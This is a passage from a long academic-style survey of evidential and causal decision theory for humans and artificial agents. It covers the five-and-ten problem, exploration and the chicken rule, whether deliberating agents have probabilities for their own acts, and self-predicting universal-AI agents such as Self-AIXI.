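4. By Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, a system that proves "if P is provable, then P" also proves P.
5. So P does have a proof, and the agent finds it and takes the 5.

P is true, but only because its first part is false. The agent's mistake is to treat P as information about what taking the $10 would bring. More thinking makes the problem worse, because the agent finds the proof through a long search. Demski and Garrabrant also consider an agent that looks for the shortest proof about its payoffs and then takes the better act. It takes the $10 here, but if a more complicated program computes the same payoffs, the misleading proof may be shorter than the straightforward one. A little uncertainty often doesn't help either, since an agent that is 95 percent sure it faces this problem can make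 the same mistake when it reasons about the case in which it does.

Learning from experience may not correct an agent's estimates for acts it doesn't take. Garrabrant (2017), in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, considers an agent that uses a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them as if traders were betting on them. The agent chooses between $5 and $10 by comparing its expected payoffs conditional on taking each, and it may never settle on the $10. A bet on what happens if the agent takes the $10 is void when it takes the $5, so traders who undervalue the $10 lose nothing, and their error can persist.

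People seem to have no difficulty thinking about acts they know they won't take. Someone who knows that she will take the $10 might find taking the $5 so strange that she thinks "I'd have to be blind!" Demski and Garrabrant observe that this absurd thought is harmless, because the $5 still looks worse. The formal agent, however, reaches an equally absurd conclusion about the $10 and acts on it.

### Exploration, and what more data can supply

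The most direct remedy is to make the agent sometimes take every act. Under *epsilon-exploration*, it takes a random act with a small probability epsilon. The random device is independent of the lesion, so it makes a equal to b by design. It can also outweigh slips whose probability depends on the lesion. Suppose that the smoker slips once in a million times if she has the lesion and nine times in a million if she does not, but that a random device also makes her abstain once in a thousand times. The lesion then has probability 0.899 given abstaining, and EDT again recommends smoking.

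Exploration also gives the five-and-ten agent the experience it lacked. If the agent faces similar choices often enough, it sometimes takes the $10, receives $10 and corrects its estimate. Demski and Garrabrant add that the agent must not be able to predict when it will explore. If it could tell that it would not explore this round, it could treat what it learned by exploring as irrelevant, and the untaken act would again have probability zero. They suggest a rule that makes the agent explore by taking a different act whenever it is too sure of what it will do.

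An agent that experiments at random will occasionally act badly, and the results may mislead it when others can predict its settled habits but not its experiments. Soares and Fallenstein call the general idea of inducing uncertainty unsatisfactory. The slip calculation supports them in one respect, since the conditional probabilities then depend on the source of the uncertainty. A well-chosen random device gives sensible answers because its designer made it independent of the hidden states, but stray hardware faults may not be independent of them.

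Statisticians meet a similar zero in *off-policy evaluation*, which means estimating how well one policy would do from records of decisions made under another. A common method weights each recorded outcome by

π_new(A|x) / π_old(A|x),

the probability of the recorded act under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. Suppose that a hospital has never given a certain drug to patients over 80, and its doctors want to know what would happen if they did. For these patients the old policy gives the drug probability zero. Positivity fails, and the hospital's records contain no outcomes to weight. More varied data can fill this gap. The doctors might find another hospital that treats such patients, or run a trial that assigns the drug at random.

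More data cannot supply the missing conditional probability if an agent's code makes an act impossible in a given situation. A million runs in that situation would produce a million records of the same act. Records from other agents might show what the untaken act causes, but none is a case of this code performing it, so they can't show what a predictor who had read the code would have done in such a case. Exploration doesn't supply such a case either, because it replaces the code with different code under which the act is possible. That may be all a designer needs, but the original agent still doesn't learn how to evaluate the act.

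### Conditional probability without the ratio

The gap looks different if conditional probability does not come from a ratio at all. The philosopher Karl Popper and the mathematician Alfréd Rényi each gave axioms that take it as the basic notion, and Hájek defends this approach. In Popper's system, the main axiom is a product rule:

P(A and B, given C) = P(A, given B and C) × P(B, given C).

If C is a necessary truth, this becomes P(A and B) = P(A, given B) × P(B), so the ratio formula still holds whenever P(B) is above zero. But P(A, given B) can also have a value when P(B) is zero. Suppose someone has seen a die land on an odd number. She now gives "even" probability zero, but the probability that it landed even, given that it landed even, should still be 1. Popper's axioms allow this value, while the ratio formula would require dividing by zero. Fitelson and Hájek use the same axioms to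 repair the definition of independence, so that a proposition with probability zero depends on itself.

EDT can then compare acts that the agent is certain she will not perform. In Newcomb's problem, an agent who is certain that she will take both boxes may still assign probability 0.9 to getting the million, conditional on taking one box. EDT still recommends taking one box, although she is sure she won't. This is uncomfortable, but people do sometimes foresee that they will choose badly.

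The weakness of this remedy is that the axioms do not determine the conditional probability's value. Myrvold (2014), in *You Can't Always Get What You Want*, points out that when P(B) is zero, the product rule becomes 0 = x × 0, which is true for every x. A smoker who is certain that she will smoke can therefore set the probability of the lesion given abstaining at 0.9, 0.5 or 0.1 without contradicting any of her other opinions.

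Intuition is unreliable in such cases. Myrvold takes an example from Hájek in which someone picks a number between 0 and 1 uniformly at random. Given that the number is either 1/4 or 3/4, the probability of 1/4 seems to be one half. But the same event can be described by the square root of the number, and larger roots are more probable than smaller ones, in proportion to their size. Given that the root is either 1/2 or √3/2, it may therefore seem more likely to be √3/2, even though these are the same two possibilities as 1/4 and 3/4. Myrvold concludes that anyone who wants such probabilities must stipulate them, and should state which values they have chosen.

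Hájek's approach is more persuasive when the agent has a firm opinion about how her act and the state are connected. Her trust in the predictor does not weaken as she becomes less likely to take one box, so it would be odd for that trust to vanish when the probability reaches zero. The smoker has no comparable opinion about a slip she is certain will not occur. She might sensibly keep the lesion's probability at 0.9 because abstaining would not cure it, but that reasoning relies on the causal judgment that Eells wanted to keep out of EDT's formula.

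### Supposing the act instead of conditioning on it

Causal decision theorists use that judgment openly. In *Decision and foreknowledge*, Gallow imagines someone who can take either $1 or $100. An oracle who sees the future tells her that she will take the $1. Gallow argues that she should still take the $100, because the prophecy changes neither what she wants nor what each choice would bring.

CDT can reach this answer because it assigns a value even to an act the agent is certain not to perform. For every act A and every possible world w, Gallow assumes a function that gives the probabilities of the worlds that would result if the agent chose A in w. To evaluate A, the agent averages the desirability of those results, using her actual probabilities for w. She is certain that she is in a world where she takes the $1. If she took the $100 in that world, she would have $100, so that act is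 worth 100 and the other is worth 1. In the smoker's case, this method keeps the probability of the lesion at 0.9 for both acts and favors smoking, without a theory of slips.

The agent must, however, set aside her foreknowledge while she makes the supposition. Gallow compares her to a man who knows that he will stay in bed and miss an important meeting. This knowledge does not excuse him, since he would not have had it if he had got up. A rival theory by the philosopher Reuben Stern holds foreknowledge fixed when evaluating each act. If the oracle has said that the agent will take only the $100, then evaluating the $1 means supposing both that she takes only the $1 and that she takes only the $100. This is a contradiction, so the evaluation is again undefined, much like 0/0.

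For artificial agents, it is less clear what to suppose. Soares and Fallenstein object that CDT usually represents the act as a single node in a causal diagram and cuts it off from its causes, whereas a machine's act arises from many transistors. If some choices take more computation and might overheat the machine, a diagram that leaves out the transistors may not represent this risk. Demski and Garrabrant add that when the code logically implies one act, supposing another means supposing a logical impossibility, which most theories of counterfactuals do not cover.

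A causal theorist could instead suppose that the machine departs from its program at the last moment. This is possible, but it is also a slip, and the theorist avoids the cosmic-ray problem only by stipulating that the slip has no cause and leaves everything else as it was. The stipulation is reasonable for someone who wants to isolate the effects of an act, but an evidentialist would ask why an agent should care about such a strange event.

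### A rule for doing otherwise

Another remedy keeps the agent from becoming certain that it will not take an act. Under the *chicken rule*, an agent that can prove it will not take some act immediately takes that act. Finding such a proof would therefore make the proof's conclusion false. If the agent's proof system proves only truths, no such proof exists, and the agent never has to apply the rule.

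The rule also blocks the misleading proof in the five-and-ten problem. The agent can prove that taking the $10 brings $10. If it could also prove that taking the $10 brings nothing, it could combine the two proofs to show that it will not take the $10, and the rule would then make it take the $10. *Musings on Exploration* compares this with exploration by logical-inductor agents, which take an act when they are sufficiently sure they won't. It adds that proof-based agents explore even without an explicit rule, because an agent that can prove it will not take an act can also prove that the act would have arbitrarily good results, which leads it to take the act.

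But an agent that cannot foresee its own act may also lose the protection that self-knowledge gave it. In *Exploiting EDT*, Fallenstein (2014) doubted that the smoking lesion was a good objection to EDT for artificial agents, because they would know their own goals and could use the tickle defense. Fallenstein and Soares therefore devised a case in which the hidden fact is correlated with a prediction of the agent's act.

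An artificial agent that trades on the stock market assigns a 0.4 percent probability to a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher, who has the agent's source code and predicts its behavior perfectly, finds out whether there is a scandal. She then e-mails the agent to ask for $100 million, but only if there is no scandal and the agent will pay, or if there is a scandal and the agent will refuse. She explains this rule in the e-mail but doesn't say which case holds. Conditional on paying, there is no scandal and the agent loses $100 million, while conditional on refusing, there is a scandal and it loses $150 million, so EDT recommends paying.

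Paying does not prevent a scandal. An agent disposed to pay receives the message 99.6 percent of the time and loses about $100.2 million on average. An agent disposed to refuse loses $0.6 million on average, because it suffers a scandal just as often but never pays the researcher. Fallenstein notes that the agent pays for the same reason that EDT favors one box in Newcomb's problem. Unlike a disposition to take one box, which makes an agent rich, a disposition to pay makes the researcher more likely to target it. In a comment on the post, Demski adds that an EDT agent who knew of the scheme in advance would set up its e-mail to send the researcher's messages to spam.

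Demski also asks whether the tickle defense could save an agent that had already opened the message. The agent might reason that it is the type that pays and that the researcher has predicted this. Her prediction would have been the same even if it now refused, so refusing would not be evidence of a scandal, and it should refuse. Demski finds this implausible because, if the agent supposes that it refuses, it would probably think that the researcher had foreseen the refusal. The two lines of reasoning rest on different theories of slips, since a refusal is no evidence of a scandal if it would be a glitch that the researcher missed, but conclusive evidence if she would have foreseen it.

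The chicken rule favors the second theory. An agent that follows the rule can't prove whether it will pay, but it still trusts the researcher to have predicted correctly. Refusing is therefore evidence of a scandal again, and the agent pays. Demski writes in the comments on Fallenstein's post, "The tickle defense fails as a result of the chicken rule." The rule gives the untaken act a well-defined conditional probability by keeping the agent from knowing its own choice, but the researcher can still predict that choice. The correlation between the choice and the prediction therefore remains, and it costs the agent $100 million.

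## The view that an agent has no probabilities for the acts it is choosing between

The chicken rule stops an agent from becoming certain that it won't take some act. Some philosophers think a deliberating agent needs no such rule, because she has no probabilities for the acts she is choosing between. Spohn (1977), in *Where Luce and Krantz Do Really Generalize Savage's Decision Model*, criticized Jeffrey's theory for assigning probabilities to those acts. Levi (2007) defends the same view in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, and philosophers know the view by a slogan close to that title.

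Hájek's *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016) rejects the view, which it illustrates with a diner choosing between red and white wine. If Spohn and Levi are right, she can't rationally give red a probability of 2/3 while she is deciding, although her waiter can and she could have the day before. Levi applies the view only to the current choice, and Ledwig's *The no probabilities for acts-principle* (2005) also argues for restricting it to acts the agent can perform now.

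### Two versions of the thesis

Rabinowicz (2002), in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, distinguishes a weak thesis from a strong one. The weak thesis is that an agent never assigns probability zero or one to any of the options she is choosing among. The strong thesis is that she assigns them no probabilities at all.

For an agent who has act probabilities, the weak thesis amounts to positivity, since if two exclusive options both have a probability above zero, neither can have probability one. Its defenders, though, hold it because they think that someone who is certain she won't drink the white wine is no longer choosing whether to drink it. They would say that Gallow's agent, who learns from an oracle that she will take the $1, no longer has a decision to make, so there is nothing for EDT to get wrong. Hájek objects that a diner who is certain she will choose the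 red is still able to choose the white.

Levi accepts the idea behind the weak thesis but not Rabinowicz's wording, because a probability of zero does not always mean certainty that something is false. If someone tosses a fair coin forever, the proportion of heads will approach one half with probability one, but sequences in which it doesn't are still possible. An agent with infinitely many equally likely options would give each one probability zero but still regard them all as open. Levi therefore requires only that each option be a "serious possibility", meaning that it is compatible with everything the agent fully believes. This version does not guarantee positivity, because an option can be a serious possibility and have probability zero, in which case the ratio formula still gives 0/0.

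### Betting on one's own choice

The best-known argument for the strong thesis is about how belief is measured. *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction* (Liu and Price 2019) starts from Frank Ramsey's 1926 definition of degrees of belief in terms of the bets a person would accept. Suppose someone would pay up to $45 for a ticket that pays $100 if it rains, and would sell the ticket for $45 or more. Her betting rate for rain is 45/100, so her probability for rain is 0.45.

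This method fails when people bet on their own choices. Suppose the diner values white wine $4 more than red, and someone offers her tickets that pay only if she chooses red. The table extends an example from Rabinowicz.

| Price | Prize | Price ÷ prize | Gain if she chooses red | Does she buy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $15 | 0.67 | $5 | Yes |
| $4 | $6 | 0.67 | $2 | No |
| $95 | $100 | 0.95 | $5 | Yes |
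| $1 | $4 | 0.25 | $3 | No |

She buys a ticket whenever the gain is more than $4, and then chooses red to collect the prize. The ratio of price to prize, which should reveal her confidence that she will choose red, does not affect whether she buys. She therefore has no betting rate for red, and Spohn concludes that she has no probability for it.

Rabinowicz objects that the agent would pay $95 only if she were sure of choosing red afterward. That requires her to be sure that she will act rationally, and if she can also work out which option is rational, she already knows what she will do. The argument for the strong thesis would then conflict with the weak one. Rabinowicz repairs the argument by supposing only that she thinks she would probably choose red after buying the ticket. The offer then makes red more probable, so we cannot infer from her response how probable red was before the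 offer.

The repaired argument seems to rule out probabilities for future choices too, which Levi allows. A bet offered today on whether she will go running next month would also change her motives. Rabinowicz considers avoiding this problem by imagining that she forgets the bet as soon as she has made it. The bet would then not affect her motives for next month's run, but it could still affect her choice of wine, because she makes that choice at the same time as the bet and cannot forget the bet first.

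Levi's version treats the wine and the bet as a single choice. Suppose white is worth 10 to the diner and red 6, and a ticket pays 100 if she chooses white. If the ticket costs 99, buying it and choosing white is worth 11, white without the ticket is worth 10, red without it 6, and red with it −93. She would buy the ticket at any price up to 100, so her betting rate for white is 1. If that is also her probability, she is certain to choose white, and by the weak thesis red was never an option. The same reasoning removes the inferior options from every decision, so principles of rational choice have nothing left to rule out. Levi avoids this result by denying that she has probabilities for her acts.

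Rabinowicz replies that the diner's willingness to buy the ticket and choose white doesn't show what she would pay for the ticket alone. A driver behind a slow car may be willing to change lanes and accelerate, but he won't accelerate if he doubts that he will change lanes. Levi answers that the diner controls both the wine and the ticket, so she has no such doubt. Hájek's objection seems stronger. Even if the diner is certain that she will choose rationally, she may not have worked out which option is rational, and until she has, both remain possible for her. Levi could restrict his argument to ideal agents who see the answer at once, but Hájek points out that such agents wouldn't need to deliberate.

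Hájek also gives a case in which a bet changes the belief it is meant to measure. He is highly confident that he will fall asleep tonight. If he stood to win a million dollars by falling asleep, he would lie awake worrying about it, and his confidence would drop. Nobody would infer that he has no probability for falling asleep when there is no bet. James Joyce, a causal decision theorist whom Liu and Price quote, likewise says that act probabilities are only difficult to measure.

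Rabinowicz describes a contract that could in principle measure an agent's probabilities for her own acts. The agent agrees to trade, at a fixed price, a ticket that pays a prize if she performs the act. She has no idea whether she will have to buy or sell the ticket, so the contract gives her no motive to perform the act or avoid it. Suppose she judges such contracts by their worst case. She expects to lose by buying if the price is higher than the prize times her probability for the act, and by selling if it is lower. She therefore accepts only if the price divided by the prize equals her probability. Rabinowicz admits that such complete uncertainty about whether one will buy or sell is rare. The method also depends on how she judges the contract, and under Levi's own rule for choosing in such uncertainty she would refuse even the fair price.

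In his 2007 reply, Levi says he always meant the betting argument to depend on equating probabilities with betting rates. He allows that a deliberating agent could have probabilities for her acts in some other sense, but calls them a "useless epiphenomenon". The argument shows that bets can't reveal these probabilities, which is a reason to reject them only if they have no other use.

### Are act probabilities useless?

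Spohn argued that an agent's probabilities for her own acts play no part in choice. The diner needs to know what each wine would lead to and how much she would like it, not how likely she is to order it. This is nearly true in EDT, because the size of P(A) cancels from the ratio formula as long as her conditional opinions stay the same. Joyce agrees that "I am likely to do it, so I should" is always bad reasoning, but he still wants act probabilities in the theory because he thinks they help explain how decisions cause acts.

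Rabinowicz answers that uselessness is no reason to give up an opinion. If the diner's habits gave her good grounds yesterday for a probability of 0.7, she doesn't lose those grounds when she opens the menu. The probability might save her effort, since she needn't think hard about an unattractive option she is unlikely to take. Some theories also describe deliberation as a process in which act probabilities change until they settle.

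Hájek adds that probabilities mainly serve to express uncertainty, whether or not anyone uses them to choose. He borrows a comparison from Edward Elliott. Standard decision theory makes no use of how much a person would like it to rain, apart from the effect on her plans, but nobody concludes that she has no preference about the weather. Hájek seems right about what people believe. Spohn's argument better supports the narrower conclusion that a model of choice can leave out act probabilities.

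### Ramsey's thesis about the past

In 1929 Ramsey made a claim that bears more directly on whether acts are evidence: "any possible present volition of ours is (for us) irrelevant to any past event". Other people can treat a person's choice as a sign of what happened earlier, and so can she later on. But while she is choosing, her choice affects only her probabilities for the future. In the same essay, Ramsey remarked that a person's present act is not "an intellectual problem" for her, because it is something for her to make true rather than find out. Liu and Price use the second remark to explain why she has no probability for the act.

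If Ramsey is right, the smoker's choice gives her no evidence about a lesion she was born with, and choosing boxes gives the agent no evidence about a prediction already made. EDT would then agree with CDT in both cases, even if the agent felt no tickle and didn't know her own beliefs and desires. In earlier work, Price defended EDT by proposing that agents treat free acts as probabilistically independent of everything except their effects.

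Ramsey's thesis does not follow from the strong thesis. The strong thesis denies that the agent has P(A), while Ramsey's thesis is about P(S|A), and Ramsey thought that a person could have a degree of belief in one thing given another without a definite degree of belief in the other. An agent might have no probability for one-boxing and still give the million a probability of 0.9 given that she takes one box. Being free to ignore evidence about what one will do also does not make the act irrelevant to the past. Joyce (2007) argues in *Are Newcomb problems really decisions?* that deliberating agents can believe what they want about their own acts, but also that Newcomb problems are genuine counterexamples to EDT.

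Hájek finds no argument for the strong thesis in Ramsey's words. A chooser usually has evidence about her choice, such as what she did in similar situations, and she may also feel a slight inclination that nobody else can detect. One-boxers can object on different grounds. Ramsey grants that the agent will treat her choice as evidence about the past once she has made it, so she can foresee that if she takes one box, she will immediately become 90 percent confident that she will get a million dollars. Conditional probabilities normally represent opinions like this one, so Ramsey's followers need to explain why she should disregard it when choosing. They can reply that she is deciding what to do, not guessing what she will learn, but someone who ranks acts by their news value will not see why that difference matters.

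### The transparency of one's own mind

Hájek rejects the strong thesis because he thinks an agent is better placed than an onlooker to predict her acts, since she knows more about her own inclinations. Liu and Price (2019), in *Heart of DARCness*, respond with an idea from the philosopher Richard Moran. If someone asks a woman whether she believes it is raining, she normally looks out of the window instead of examining her mind. The question about her belief is *transparent* to a question about the weather. In the same way, she answers "What will you do?" by considering what is worth doing, and she comes to know what she will do by deciding.

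They imagine a hotel owner asking a guest at breakfast whether he will have toast and, immediately afterward, whether he expects to order toast today. The second question is odd because the guest can only hear it as a repeat of the first. To answer it as a prediction, he would have to stop deciding and study himself as he might study another guest.

Hájek also objects that probabilities would have to vanish when deliberation starts and reappear when it ends. Liu and Price answer this without appealing to transparency. They point out that deliberating is a way of updating one's opinions, and updating takes time. Suppose that Miss Marple is 75 percent confident that the butler did it, then finds new evidence and is still thinking it over. It would be misleading to report her confidence as 75 percent, and she has no new figure yet. Such gaps are common in anyone who takes time to think. Marple's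 gap would close if she could think instantly, but Liu and Price believe that transparency rules out self-prediction no matter how fast the agent thinks.

That stronger claim is harder to establish. Hájek observes that a person can have a credence without attending to it. Transparency may show that the guest can't decide about the toast and predict his decision in a single act of thought, but he could still have an expectation he formed last night while he decides. Liu and Price reply that we can call this leftover expectation a credence, as long as we agree that it has no authority over the decision.

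They think much of the dispute is verbal for similar reasons. Joyce counts an intention as partly a belief about what one will do, so he says that deliberation produces such beliefs. Ramsey and Levi say that deliberation doesn't produce them, because they don't count an intention as a belief. Both sides accept that a deliberating agent may set aside her earlier evidence about what she is likely to do. This is a convincing account of how Joyce and Levi differ, but the dispute is not only verbal for EDT, because the ratio formula divides by P(A) and has no value unless last night's expectation counts as P(A).

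In *Deliberation and prediction*, Vavova says that Hájek parodies the argument from free agency and overlooks the most plausible version of the thesis, which she credits to Berislav Marušić. She imagines deciding whether to train for a marathon when she has kept only 30 percent of her past exercise resolutions. In a second case, she would certainly train but has only a 30 percent chance of winning a place in the marathon by lottery. A bookmaker should offer the same odds in both cases. But Vavova thinks she should not regard them the same way herself, because it is up to her whether she keeps training.

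She concludes that deliberation makes predicting one's own acts harder but not impossible. A smoker who wants to quit should know how often people fail, since that is a reason to arrange support. This view is more believable than the strong thesis, but it changes EDT less, because the agent may keep her act probabilities. Levi could also accept the 30 percent figure, since it concerns many future choices about training and not the one the agent is making now.

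### EDT without act probabilities

If the strong thesis is true, the tickle defense fails in the form that Eells gave it. The thesis rules out only unconditional probabilities for acts, so a woman could perhaps still assign a probability to smoking (A) given a set of beliefs and desires (T). But the defense also assumes that she is certain of T, which makes P(A|T) equal to P(A). Since the thesis rules out P(A), the defense can't use Bayes' theorem, which requires dividing by P(A|T).

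The zero-probability problem changes too. No act has probability zero, so 0/0 never arises, but the ratio formula now has no value for any act, including the one the agent will perform. Rabinowicz suggests that she could have conditional probabilities without act probabilities, provided that some complete and consistent set of probabilities could contain them. Levi accepts theories that weigh results by their probability given each act, though not Jeffrey's version. Such a theory can express screening off by comparing two acts directly:

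P(S | A and T) = P(S | B and T).

The strong thesis does not settle whether this equation holds. If the agent's probability for the million is 0.9 given that it takes one box and 0.1 given that it takes both, EDT still recommends taking one box.

CDT may lose more, because the gaps spread. For any event E that depends probabilistically on the act, Rabinowicz gives the formula

P(A) = [P(E) − P(E | not A)] / [P(E | A) − P(E | not A)].

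If the agent in Newcomb's problem also gives the million an unconditional probability of 0.66, her probability for one-boxing must be (0.66 − 0.1)/(0.9 − 0.1) = 0.7. So under the strong thesis she can't have a probability for the million. CDT can still recommend taking both boxes, because that is better by $1,000 whatever the probability is. In Skyrms's Nice Demon case, though, CDT's verdict depended on the agent's 90 percent confidence that the demon had predicted the first act. She was certain that the prediction was right, so this was also her probability for performing that act. Without that probability, CDT can't compare the two acts, while EDT still values them at 1 and 2.

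Hájek considers it a serious problem that the gaps spread in this way. He imagines choosing between holidays in Italy and Iraq, and believing that his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq. Under the strong thesis, he could not say how likely she is to worry.

Levi accepts such consequences and concludes that Newcomb's problem, as usually presented, is not a proper decision problem. The usual presentation gives the probability of each choice given the prediction, but EDT needs the probability of each prediction given the choice. To convert one into the other, the agent needs probabilities for the predictions, and these imply probabilities for her choices. Suppose that predictions of either kind are right 90 percent of the time, but a prediction of one-boxing has a probability of only 0.1. Then she takes one box with probability 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18, and the probability of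 the million given that she takes one box is 0.09/0.18 = 0.5, not 0.9. Levi is right that this conversion requires act probabilities, but an agent who starts with probabilities for the prediction given each choice doesn't need to make it.

### A program that forecasts its own output

A program can run a forecasting routine while it compares its options. Suppose it took one box in 700 of 1,000 similar logged cases, and found the million in 630 of those 700. The routine assigns a probability of 0.7 to one-boxing and 0.63 to one-boxing and finding the million, so by the ratio formula the probability of the million given one-boxing is 0.63/0.7 = 0.9. The program uses the probability of its own act in choosing, so the strong thesis seems false of it.

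Liu and Price discuss the similar case of a person whose phone forecasts his choices as he makes them. They grant that the thesis is trivially false of the person and phone together, but they don't count the phone as part of the agent, because it isn't responsible for what he decides. One could exclude the forecasting routine from the agent in the same way. The thesis would then be about the part of the program that makes the choice, and the program as a whole could still use the forecast.

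They also imagine two creatures that choose at random. One tosses a coin inside its head and, while the coin is in the air, can think that it has a 50 percent chance of turning left. The other has to unplug its own processor and toss that, so it can't think about the result until the processor lands. An engineer could build either, and a program that runs its forecaster alongside its decision procedure resembles the creature with the coin.

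Self-forecasting has limits. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) describes a case in which researchers have a machine that predicts people's acts with 99 percent accuracy, and they show one of its predictions to a rebellious subject named Bob. If the machine gives an act a probability of at least 50 percent, Bob refuses to do it, and otherwise he does it. He therefore never does whatever the machine rates as more likely. A program could respond to its own forecasts in the same way. The case resembles the proof that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to tell, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop.

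Bob's case rules out accurate forecasts only for agents that respond to them in certain ways, so it is not enough to defend the strong thesis. If a program performs an act with probability 1 − q whenever its forecast is q, a forecast of 0.5 is exactly right. Most programs don't act against their forecasts. But a program can't always forecast its choice by running a complete copy of itself, since the copy would call the forecaster again, and so on without end. It then needs a shortcut, such as the log.

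A forecast from the log can also violate the weak thesis. If the program took both boxes in all 1,000 cases, a routine that reports raw frequencies gives one-boxing a probability of zero, and the ratio formula returns 0/0. The decision procedure may still be able to take one box, for instance if this case offers a larger prize than any in the log.

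## The view that a learning agent should model its own policy and treat its acts as evidence

A program that forecasts its own choice from a log has a simple self-model, a probability distribution over its own next acts. Researchers in universal artificial intelligence, the mathematical theory of ideal learning agents, have studied how such a self-model should change with experience and what the agent should infer from its own acts. After each act, their agent receives a *percept*, which consists of an observation and a reward, and then acts again. The agent starts with a weighted collection of hypotheses, called a mixture, and updates the weights by Bayes' theorem.

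### Conditioning on the next act or on the whole policy

An agent with several decisions ahead of it could treat only its next act as evidence, or everything it plans to do. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, define a version of EDT for each. Let h be the history so far, a the next act, e the next percept, and μ the agent's model of the world, which includes probabilities for its own acts. The *action-evidential* value of a policy weights each possible percept by

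μ(e | h, a).

The *policy-evidential* value of a policy π weights it by

μ(e | h, and every act from now to the end of the agent's life agrees with π).

In both cases, the agent adds the utility of the percept to the value of continuing from there. The agent has a finite life because the probability that its actions agree with a policy forever would typically be zero. Everitt and colleagues also require every action to have positive probability in every hidden state, although the agent's actual policy is deterministic.

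One of their worked problems is a version of the smoking lesion in which a parasite attracts people to cats. The agent has the parasite with probability 0.5 and can see a doctor, who cures it. If it does not see the doctor, an infected agent falls ill immediately with probability 0.8 and otherwise meets a kitten, while a healthy agent always meets one. Infected agents pet the kitten with probability 0.8 and healthy ones with probability 0.2. Every untreated infected agent eventually falls ill. Seeing the doctor is worth −4, petting the kitten is worth 1, and the illness is worth −10.

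Both versions of EDT recommend leaving the kitten alone, because the probability of infection is then only 1/21. They disagree about the doctor. An action-evidential agent that stays at home expects to fall ill immediately with probability 0.4, so staying at home is worth

0.4 × (−10) + 0.6 × (−10/21) ≈ −4.3,

and it pays the doctor. A policy-evidential agent also conditions on leaving alone any kitten it meets later. That lowers the probability of immediate illness to 10/31 and makes staying at home worth about −3.5, so it doesn't see the doctor. It draws comfort from an encounter that may never happen.

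The size of this effect depends on an odd detail in the formal version. An agent that has just fallen ill makes a second choice, which has no consequences, and μ gives it only a 50 percent chance of choosing as π does. Conditioning on agreement with π therefore halves the weight of immediate illness. If the sick agent had no second choice, that probability would be 20/41 and staying at home would be worth about −5.1, so the policy-evidential agent would see the doctor too. Infected agents rarely meet a kitten, so they rarely get the chance to depart from the policy. For an agent that conditioned on being the *kind* of agent that would leave a kitten alone, the probability of infection would be 0.2 and staying at home would be worth −2.

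### Self-AIXI and evidence about later acts

The best-known ideal agent in this field is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. It considers every environment that a computer program could generate, in a broad sense of "generate", and gives simpler environments more weight. It then plans over all possible sequences of future acts. AIXI treats its own policy as outside the world it is learning about, so it needs no beliefs about which policy it is running.

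Elliot Catt and colleagues replaced most of this planning with self-prediction in *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (2023). Their agent, Self-AIXI, has a mixture ξ over environments and a separate mixture ζ over the policies it might be running. For each available act, it calculates the expected reward assuming that ζ will choose all its later acts and ξ will produce the percepts. It then takes the act with the highest expected reward.

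The agent's planning horizon can grow because its record contains the improved choices it has already made. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) explain how this happens in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*. At first the agent looks one step ahead. Once ζ has learned to predict acts chosen in this way, planning one more step on top of ζ amounts to looking two steps ahead, and so on. Catt and colleagues showed that under certain assumptions Self-AIXI's performance approaches AIXI's. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) adds that Self-AIXI must still explore enough to get accurate data about the world.

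Self-AIXI uses its acts to update ζ, its beliefs about its own policy, and its percepts to update ξ, its beliefs about the environment. An act is therefore evidence about which policy the agent is running and what it will do later, but not about hidden facts in the environment. Suppose the agent can start a two-day job at a cost of 6. The job pays 10 if the agent works again tomorrow and nothing otherwise. The agent gives equal weight to a diligent policy, which works each day with probability 0.9, and an idle one, which works each day with probability 0.1. If the agent works today, the probability that it is running the diligent policy rises to 0.9, so the probability that it works tomorrow is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Starting the job is then worth 8.2 − 6 = 2.2. Without this update, the probability that it works tomorrow would stay at 0.5, and starting would be worth 5 − 6 = −1.

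Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, found that one equation in the original paper omits this update. They think the omission is a mistake, since it conflicts with the rest of the paper. Taken literally, the equation would make Self-AIXI "a kind of one-step causal decision theorist", an agent that holds its beliefs about its own policy fixed while comparing the acts it could take now.

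### A policy class that contains the agent

Self-AIXI can learn to predict itself only if ζ gives some weight to the policy it is running. Game theorists call this kind of condition a *grain of truth*. It is hard to meet because the agent's policy depends on ζ. If a designer adds the policy to the mixture, the mixture changes, which may change the policy, so the agent may no longer be running the one that was added. Catt and colleagues assumed that a suitable class of policies existed but did not construct one.

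Wyeth and colleagues construct one with a *reflective oracle*, an idealised device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult it. A typical question is whether a program outputs 1 with a probability above some number q. Like Bob, who defied every prediction, a program could query the oracle about whether it will output 1 with a probability above one half and then do the opposite, so any fixed answer would be wrong. The oracle avoids this contradiction by answering at random when the probability is exactly q. If it answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 half the time, and neither answer is false.

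The policies that a program can compute with a reflective oracle form a class with the property Self-AIXI needs. Wyeth and colleagues prove that this class contains a mixture that gives weight to all its members, and a Self-AIXI policy built from that mixture. The result still holds if the environments can use the oracle. No program can implement a reflective oracle, but some reflective oracles are *limit-computable*, which means that a program can compute approximations that converge to their answers, but there is no general way to compute how close each approximation is.

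This removes one gap in the argument that Self-AIXI matches AIXI, but the argument also requires the agent to be "reasonable off-policy", a condition that Wyeth and colleagues do not address. They call it slightly unnatural and say that nobody has shown it to hold for any combination of policy and environment classes.

The self-model's predicted future acts may bring less reward than the best possible ones. Meulemans and colleagues state a version of the condition that limits how much larger this shortfall can be after an arbitrary act than after an act the agent would be expected to take. If the agent values each later reward at 90 percent of the one before, the average shortfall may be at most about 11 percent larger. The condition could fail because an agent gets little practice at what follows the acts it avoids. Meulemans and colleagues show that it does fail for a Solomonoff mixture,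 the standard mixture over all computable hypotheses, in which each extra bit of description halves a hypothesis's weight. They avoid the problem with agents that plan further ahead as time passes, but these agents lose much of the saving that self-prediction was supposed to bring.

### One prior over the agent and its world

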